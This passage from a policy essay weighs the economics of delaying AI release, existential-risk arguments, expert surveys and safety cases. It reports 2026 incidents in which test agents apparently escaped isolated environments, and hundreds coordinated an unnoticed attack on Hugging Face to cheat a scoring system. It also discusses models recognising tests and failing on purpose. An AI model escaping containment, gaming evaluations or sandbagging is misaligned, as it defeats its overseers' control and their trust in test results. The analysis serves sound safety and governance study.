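An example with assumed numbers shows when this choice is worthwhile. A release has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50, while waiting loses 2 in value.

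| Situation | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with irreversible harm | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | +4 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, and release only if it is the good one | 0.9 × 10 − 2 | +7 |
| Release now and learn, with reversible harm that costs 5 in total | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | +8.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and then release | 4 − 2 | +2 |

Waiting is best only if the harm is irreversible and the delay is informative, though the delay does not have to reveal everything. Suppose it exposes a harmful model with probability d and never raises a false alarm. Waiting then has an expected value of 2 + 5d, which is better than immediate release if d is above 40%. A supporter of a pause should therefore be able to say what people will learn during it and how likely they are to learn it.

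The example also shows why requiring confidence doesn't settle whether to release or wait. Compared with releasing at once, an informative delay loses 2 if the model is good and gains 48 if it is bad. The delay is better by 3 on average, but there is a 90% chance that it will turn out to have been a waste. If the required confidence is 95%, whichever option has the burden of proof fails, because the delay has only a 10% chance of turning out better and immediate release has only a 90% chance.

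### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extended this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector uses an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, so each year without one makes people more optimistic that none is coming. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that might be unable to stop using ChatGPT even after discovering that it harms learning.

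A regulator who cares only about expected value should let a sector switch before any disaster if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here Qₒ and Qₙ are the qualities of the old and new technologies, gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the value the sector would lose by giving up the old technology and the lasting damage beyond what the new one produces. δ measures the damage, and ρ is the discount rate.

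In this test of the model, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, the average wait is 20 years if a disaster is coming, and there is a 50% chance that a sector is stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

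A better technology should spread more slowly in this case because the model assumes that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and faster growth makes lasting damage much larger. With a 4% discount rate and 2.6% growth, the present value of a permanent stream of damage is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its current annual size. At 3.8% growth, it is 500 times that size. The benefits also last longer, so losing a few early years of them matters less.

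These timetables depend heavily on the model's assumptions. It assumes the two technologies start with equal quality, so waiting forgoes almost no benefit in the first years, but programmers already find AI tools useful. The 3.8% growth rate is very close to the 4% discount rate, which gives the distant future enormous weight. If damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal, though adoption should still be gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right values are hugely uncertain.

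Their argument about companies depends on fewer numbers. Companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A social media platform, for example, could profit from disinformation that harms democracy. This is another reason not to let developers decide alone. One remedy in the model is to let sectors with low potential damage adopt freely while the others wait until the technology has a longer safe record. A company that wants AI to run a power grid would then bear a heavier burden than one that wants it to write advertisements.

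### When people learn about harm only through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the technology's harms at the same speed whether every sector uses it or none does. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if people have to use AI to find out whether it is harmful.

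His model has two periods. The more widely people adopt AI in the first, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and that the chance of harm is 35%. The expected value of one period is then 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a regulator who could learn nothing would reject the technology. But if adoption is reversible, full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the regulator lets it continue only if it isn't. With the second period discounted by 10%, the expected value over both periods is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65, or about +0.54. Even a somewhat pessimistic regulator should then allow full adoption, because the information is worth more than the expected loss.

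With these numbers, if adoption is irreversible, it is best for about 46% of potential users to adopt at first, which gives a fair chance of discovering the harm without committing everyone to it. In Gans's model, an optimistic regulator facing irreversible adoption should slow down to learn, while a pessimistic one may have reason to allow more adoption than it otherwise would.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, not extinction. He points out that laboratory tests can reveal direct effects but not how people will adapt. For example, generative AI might at first make school assessments unreliable and discourage students, but later give them personal tutors. A trial that measured only the early effect could lead a regulator to delay a useful product.

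Both approaches can be right, but for different harms. Before a developer sells a model, testers can check whether it gives useful instructions for making a weapon, so they may learn a lot during a delay. A mistake could also be irreversible, so in this case the developer should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. But laboratory tests can't show how a model will affect wages. If regulators can limit the damage, for instance by supporting workers who lose their jobs, it makes more sense to allow some use and require the developer to help measure the results.

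### Staged release

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while people can still limit them. A staged release could turn the net-benefit standard into a series of such experiments. Before each expansion, the developer would have to show that the measured effects so far were net positive, and that it could stop the next stage before any new harm became too large. It would not have to forecast the whole technology's effects in advance.

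In the example with a possible loss of 50, suppose that a first stage with 5% of users reveals whether the model is harmful, and that the harm is proportional to the number of users. The loss in the bad case is then 2.5. If delaying the release to everyone else still reduces the value by 2, the expected value is 9 − 0.25 − 2 = +6.75, almost as high as when the developer learns this in a laboratory. But if the first 5% of users are enough to cause the whole loss, the expected value falls to +2, which is lower than if the developer had released the model to everyone at once.

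A staged release could also produce better evidence than an ordinary launch. If the developer chose the first users by lottery, people still on the waiting list would form a control group. If it gave access to whole towns in random order, researchers could measure some effects on people who never use the model, such as changes in local hiring. They could not isolate the model's effect on national politics or on a national job market.

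Rare harms are difficult to catch in a small stage of a rollout. If none of 10,000 users suffers a particular harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Among ChatGPT's claimed 800 million weekly users, that rate would mean 240,000 victims. Slow harms are difficult to catch even in a large stage. If people lose skills over ten years, a one-year trial will probably miss the loss, and by the time it appears the developer may have replaced the model several times. Each replacement can also have new abilities that make the earlier evidence out of date.

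The developer must also be able to stop the deployment, which is impossible for a model that anyone can download and difficult for one that businesses have built into their work. Regulators also need to hear about harm in time. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and had not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks unclear wording in the law may be partly to blame. A regulator that relies on the developer's reports could approve the next stage without knowing what went wrong in the last one.

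Some dangers arise before the first stage begins. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how, in 2026, unreleased models broke out of the isolated environments where companies were testing them and attempted cyberattacks. A rule that applies only to release would not have prevented those attempts.

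## Making the direct existential-risk case

Mowshowitz wanted people who fear extinction to make that case directly. To do that, they have to name the threat, explain how capable systems would bring it about, estimate how likely each step is, show what a delay would achieve, and say what evidence would change their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the boldest attempt in a 2025 book. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had earlier made a more cautious one that gave a probability for every step.

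### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task.

Yudkowsky and Soares start by claiming that progress in AI will not stop at the human level. Developers also grow models instead of designing them, so engineers cannot inspect a model's plans, as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People now make sweeteners that satisfy the taste but contain almost no energy.

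A superintelligence could end up with goals far from what its developers wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and computing power, and people might switch the system off or build a rival to it. It would therefore have a reason to remove us even if it didn't hate us, and it would be better at planning than we are. Nobody would survive the first failure, so humanity could not learn from it.

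They give no percentage because they regard the outcome as almost certain. They want a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that the treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay. They compare today's AI field to alchemy, so a mature science of how models acquire goals would be the evidence most likely to change their minds.

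Reviewers mostly attacked the later steps. The philosopher William MacAskill accepted that training will leave AI systems imperfectly aligned with what people want, but replied that such systems need not be murderous. He also argued that developers can test a model and train it again, whereas evolution had no foresight and no way to check its results. Clara Collier argued in *Asterisk* magazine that the case depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book barely defends. If AI improves gradually, people can practise on systems too weak to defeat them.

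Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even gradual progress will eventually produce a first system that is able to win, and that methods which worked on weaker systems may fail on it. This is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but it doesn't establish near-certainty. Engineers often successfully extend methods to new conditions, and the book doesn't show that they would almost always fail here.

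### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them. He estimated the chance that each premise of his argument would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
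| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

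The format makes it easy to see which evidence would matter. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to align models, and the third probability fell from 40% to 10%, the total would drop to about 1.3%. If instead the first two premises were certain, the total would rise to almost 10%. Critics can also say exactly where they disagree.

Carlsmith's invited reviewers gave overall probabilities from far below 1% to more than 77%, with the highest from Soares. Soares and Yudkowsky think that splitting an argument into many steps biases the answer downwards, because people hesitate to put any step above 90% (six steps at 90% each multiply to only 53%) and forget how closely the steps are connected.

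In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objects to multiplying probabilities for a different reason. He argues that the mean is misleading when someone is unsure of each probability by a factor of ten or more. His best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, and he thinks it is more likely than not that the risk is below 3%.

To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose the risk depends on four independent premises all being true, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. The average risk is then 6.25%, while the median is only 0.8%. Two-thirds of the average comes from the one-in-sixteen chance that all four probabilities are high. The median better describes the typical world, but a regulator deciding whether to accept the risk needs the average. The example also supports doing research before release, because finding out that a single premise is weak would remove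 most of the risk.

### What surveys and forecasters have found

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest repeated survey of AI researchers. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date specified. In the 2023 round, the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

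The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The figures below come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business site (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

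These answers don't amount to a consensus. The middle half of responses ranged from 1% to 25%, and Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders have no expert agreement to defer to. Respondents also disagreed about policy. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked some respondents only about catastrophes caused by a human inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though a catastrophe with this specific cause can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe from any cause.

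Non-response is another problem. If the 90% who didn't reply would have given an average of 1%, the true mean would be under 3%. There is no evidence that they would have, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey. But the choice of respondents can matter a lot. When researchers put a version of the question to people attending a Harvard event about AI risk, the mean before the event was 50.5%. The wording was slightly different and the question was asked more than two years after the survey, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are not a typical group.

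In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent months trying to change each other's minds. They included specialists in several risks and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. These figures differ from the AI Impacts figures partly because the tournament's question had a deadline and didn't count disempowerment if people survived.

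The institute later held a second, longer exchange between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The institute also looked for an event before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer. The best candidate was a finding by independent evaluators that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether evaluators had found this would have closed only about 5% of the gap on average. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report, the institute asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Answers to that question can't be compared directly with answers about extinction either.

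Estimates by individual insiders are even harder to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments don't regulate and companies don't slow down. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade not unreasonable but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

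### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

Hinton's remark is close to the position of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

Insurers estimate risk from past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers. No past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligence to estimate its probability this way, and we can learn little about it from the extinction of animal species. Astronomers can combine observations of small asteroids with physics to estimate how often a huge one will hit the Earth, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI and governments will develop. Estimates therefore depend on personal judgement, and they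 differ by a factor of 100 or more even among people who have studied the question for months.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports anything below 1%. The second exaggerates every risk below 1%, some of them enormously. An examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of existential risk from AI are too high, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and that published medians will anchor later forecasts.

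They conclude that for its restrictions to be legitimate, a government should be able to explain them, and that citing an unexplained number is not enough. They want policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions would increase it. They partly answer this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. But that is a view about which side should lose when the evidence is poor, and someone who thinks companies need permission to endanger others can reasonably reject it.

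In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities because they let others check who has predicted AI progress accurately. Probabilities do allow that check, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress. The employee doesn't show that people who are good at predicting test scores are also good at predicting extinction.

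A reader of Marcus's newsletter makes the more useful suggestion of first working out which probability would change the decision. If a measure is worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%, people who believe the risk is 2% and people who believe it is 20% can both support it. So some policies don't need a precise figure, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the surveys can't support one.

### The agent incidents of 2026

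Until recently, most of the evidence about power-seeking AI came from theory and small experiments. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found many systems that exploited flaws in their instructions, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

In July, in one of the 2026 escapes from test environments, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. The OpenAI staff running the test did not know this was happening.

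The incident is evidence for part of Carlsmith's argument. Agents with an ordinary task cooperated to gain access that nobody had given them, because the access was useful. The incident is also a reason to doubt that developers will always contain a model while they study it.

The incident provides much weaker evidence about the later premises. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and they were already doing a hacking exercise. They showed no sign of seeking lasting power, and the damage was far less than Carlsmith's trillion dollars. OpenAI eventually noticed and moved to contain them. A more capable system might have avoided notice, but we can't tell from the incident how much more capable it would have to be.

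People will also draw different conclusions from the same event. Suppose such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should then raise it to 33%, and someone who put it at 0.1% should raise it to 0.2%. They will still disagree strongly about what to do.

### The value of delay

A delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the delay's downsides, so agreeing on that probability wouldn't by itself justify a delay.

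Let the value of a future that goes well be 1, and the value of an existential catastrophe be 0. If the developer releases now, the risk is p₁ and the expected value is 1 − p₁. A delay lowers the risk to p₂ but loses a share c of the future's value, through later cures for instance. Delay is better if

(1 − p₂)(1 − c) > 1 − p₁

which means that c has to be less than (p₁ − p₂)/(1 − p₂). If delay lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, it is worthwhile when it costs 1% of future value (0.911 against 0.900) but not when it costs 3% (0.892 against 0.900).

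| Risk without delay | Risk after delay | Largest cost at which delay is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% | 98% |

The last row is closest to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. If they are right about the danger, and if a ban would halve it, almost no loss from the ban could make it a mistake, so ignoring the benefits of AI does little harm to their argument. Someone who accepts the AI Impacts median of 10% still has to weigh benefits against harms, because a few percentage points of loss could change the answer.

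Another problem is that the surveys estimate something like p₁, whereas the case for delay depends on the difference between p₁ and p₂. Even p₁ is ambiguous, because some optimistic respondents may be assuming that governments will step in. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to what a regulator needs. For that study, 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025, both under business as usual and with pragmatic safety measures. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but only five with the measures. However, the catastrophic outcomes included losses of $100 billion, which is far from extinction, and the safety measures were not a pause.

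If a pause let reckless developers take the lead, p₂ could be higher than p₁, and the delay would then be a mistake even if it had no other downside.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. The answer depends mostly on how much people gain from extra income once they are rich.

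In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones made up the 10% and 1% figures for illustration. By the usual estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. Society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk (g/δ), which is 10 in this example.

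With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio is then 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today, so it reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the benefit of extra income fades faster, at a rate measured by γ, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. If γ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and brings a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the accepted chance of extinction is about 2%. If the annual risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all under any of these assumptions.

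Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
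| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small existential risk. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because the gain and the potential loss are both years of life. At the AI Impacts median risk estimate of 10%, a society with γ = 2 should refuse an AI that only makes it rich but accept one that also halves the death rate. The decision therefore depends on a forecast of how much medical advances from AI would reduce mortality.

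Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change mortality, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation also lives longer.

Jones acknowledges two large omissions. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is much worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, so an acceptable risk of 29% means only that the gamble is better than never using AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of pausing, and some pauses turned out to be optimal after he corrected an error in his code in August 2025.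 In a follow-up paper that year, Jones found that it would usually be worth spending at least 1% of GDP to reduce the risk.

### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, but he now argues that people alive today should accept a surprisingly high risk of it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die anyway, at a rate of 170,000 people a day.

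In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, so by this measure any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be about 33%.

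As in Jones's second model, the choice here is between now and never, but Bostrom also asks how long to wait. The answer depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting barely lowers the risk, and people die in the meantime. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes, but even then it is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best delay, as does assuming that each extra year of life matters less than the one before.

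Bostrom expects a pause to be safest after someone has built a superintelligence but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and their progress might be rapid for a few months before slowing. He therefore favours hurrying to that point in many scenarios and pausing there, often for months or a few years. In a version with safety tests, the best plan is for the developer to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this advice, because it happened during a test of a system that was supposed to be isolated.

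One of Bostrom's assumptions biases his results towards haste. His main model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.75% of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. If a one-year delay lowered the risk from 10% to 8%, it would be worthwhile as long as fewer than 2.2% of people died during that year, which is true at the actual death rate but not at Bostrom's.

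He also says his conclusion would change if medicine improved without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay might make sense, since most of them could expect to live through it.

The largest limitation is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. If future generations count as well, extinction destroys far more, and a few years' delay loses only a tiny share of a future that could last for millions of years. He notes that his own earlier work showed that even very long delays could be best on that view. In a comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless called the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. Hurried readers may well remember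 the 97% figure without its condition.

A calculation that counts only existing people still matters in practice, because the people who decide are among them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. If so, safety research could partly defeat its own purpose, because such people might respond by launching sooner.

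### What the direct case still has to estimate

The direct case is simpler than a net-benefit estimate in some important ways. It concerns one outcome, which almost everyone agrees would be terrible, so nobody has to compare a translator's lost income with a patient's cure. Its supporters can also leave out slow effects on skills or public debate unless those effects change the risk of catastrophe. And when delay would reduce the risk by a lot, they need only a rough upper limit on the harm that delay would cause.

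But the probability of catastrophe is less certain than almost any estimate of language models' benefits and harms, since economists at least have payroll records and a catastrophe has no earlier cases. Aaronson's complaint that the story has too many gaps applies to Carlsmith's figures as well, although Carlsmith shows where the gaps are. The effect of delay is even harder to predict. Anyone whose estimate is nearer 10% than 99% also needs some idea of how much good AI would have done, which is the question the direct case was supposed to avoid, to know whether a year's pause would lose 1% of the future's value or 3%.

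## Turning the existential-risk case into a test for release

A regulator could act on the existential-risk case without settling the probability of human extinction, by requiring each developer to show that a particular system is very unlikely to cause certain named disasters. This catastrophic-risk standard is close to the wording Mowshowitz preferred. He rejected the institute's sentence because no one could ever meet the standard it set, but that objection might apply to his wording too.

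*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set an acceptable level for each kind of extreme risk and that developers present evidence that their risks are below it. The developer has the burden of proof, as it would under a net-benefit standard, but has much less to prove. It would normally present its evidence in a safety case.

### How a safety case is built

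Safety cases came into use after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that they were safe by following design rules, which gave them little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't mention. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case focuses on the outcome instead. Even if a developer ran the best available tests, it has to explain why the results mean that the system is safe enough. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

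*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into six steps. Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that can operate a computer.

1. The company describes everything it will deploy, where and for how long. This includes all the running copies of the model, the software around them and the staff who review suspicious activity.
2. It names the unacceptable outcomes. "No catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the company might write that no copy of the model will leave its servers.
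3. It defends its assumptions about the setting, for example that thieves can't steal the model and that business customers will keep to their contracts.
4. It splits the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one agent together with the program that monitors it.
5. It argues that each part, acting alone, is unlikely enough to cause each unacceptable outcome.
6. It does the same for parts acting together.

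The last step is easy to neglect. OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that had studied only one agent at a time could have missed that danger.

The company attaches evidence to every claim, such as test results or reports from outside red teams. It can also give each claim a probability and combine them into an overall estimate. Other people then look for flaws in the argument. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that someone argues the other side, as in a trial. They also recommend that auditors keep checking the assumptions after release and withdraw the certificate if one fails.

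Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the limit should be lower for worse outcomes. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. They define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Their case allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompts and surrounding software, and for further training that uses over 10% of the computing power of the initial training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer needs a new case.

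### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

The simplest safety case is that the model couldn't cause the disaster even if it tried. Suppose the unacceptable outcome is that a model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after the company tries to shut it down. A red team works out what this would involve and turns it into tasks, such as renting a server with a given sum of money and installing a copy there. The company trains the model on human demonstrations of these tasks, so that it won't fail merely from lack of practice. If the model still fails, the company argues that the model couldn't cause the unacceptable outcome either.

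This works only if the disaster requires success at the tasks, and if the red team has thought of strategies about as good as those that users or the model would find. Clymer and colleagues consider the second condition hard to establish, because users will surround the model with software that the testers never tried.

If the next model completes most of the tasks, the company can no longer argue that it is unable to copy itself without permission, even though the result doesn't show that it ever will. The company could argue instead that its monitoring and restrictions would stop the model (control), or that the model wouldn't try (trustworthiness). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in turn as AI becomes more capable, and eventually to defer to AI advisers that have proved at least as reliable as human experts. The 2026 escapes from test environments are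 a warning about relying on control, since an isolated environment is a control measure.

The argument also doesn't hold if the model recognises the test, because a model that can copy itself but fails on purpose produces the same results as one that can't. Training the model on demonstrations makes deliberate failure less likely, because the model would also have to resist the training, but doesn't rule it out. Wasil and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could already sometimes tell when they were being tested.

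A model's ability to recognise tests weakens a trustworthiness argument even more, because that argument depends on good behaviour. A model that follows instructions only when it thinks someone is watching can behave the same in every test as one that always follows them. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the developer perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them trained to deceive, and asking it to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. A developer that could do this reliably would have much better evidence than behaviour alone, although deliberately trained deception may be easier to find than deception that arose by accident.

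Anthropic's recent experience resembles the first failure. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic had already promised to publish separate reports on the risk that its most capable models would sabotage its work.

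The evidence on biological weapons was no clearer. Anthropic (2026) said the same month that its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It added safeguards as a precaution, in effect moving from an inability argument to a control argument.

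Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a full argument about misalignment in eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does, without the company's knowledge, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training the company used, and tests of the models' behaviour. Each of the four is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

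Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. If four independent findings each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five, together they cut the odds by a factor of 625. But the reduction is much smaller if a misaligned model that recognises tests would have produced several of the same findings. Uncertainty shared across findings therefore weakens a safety case, just as it weakens an estimate of net benefit. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

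### How small a risk a developer can show

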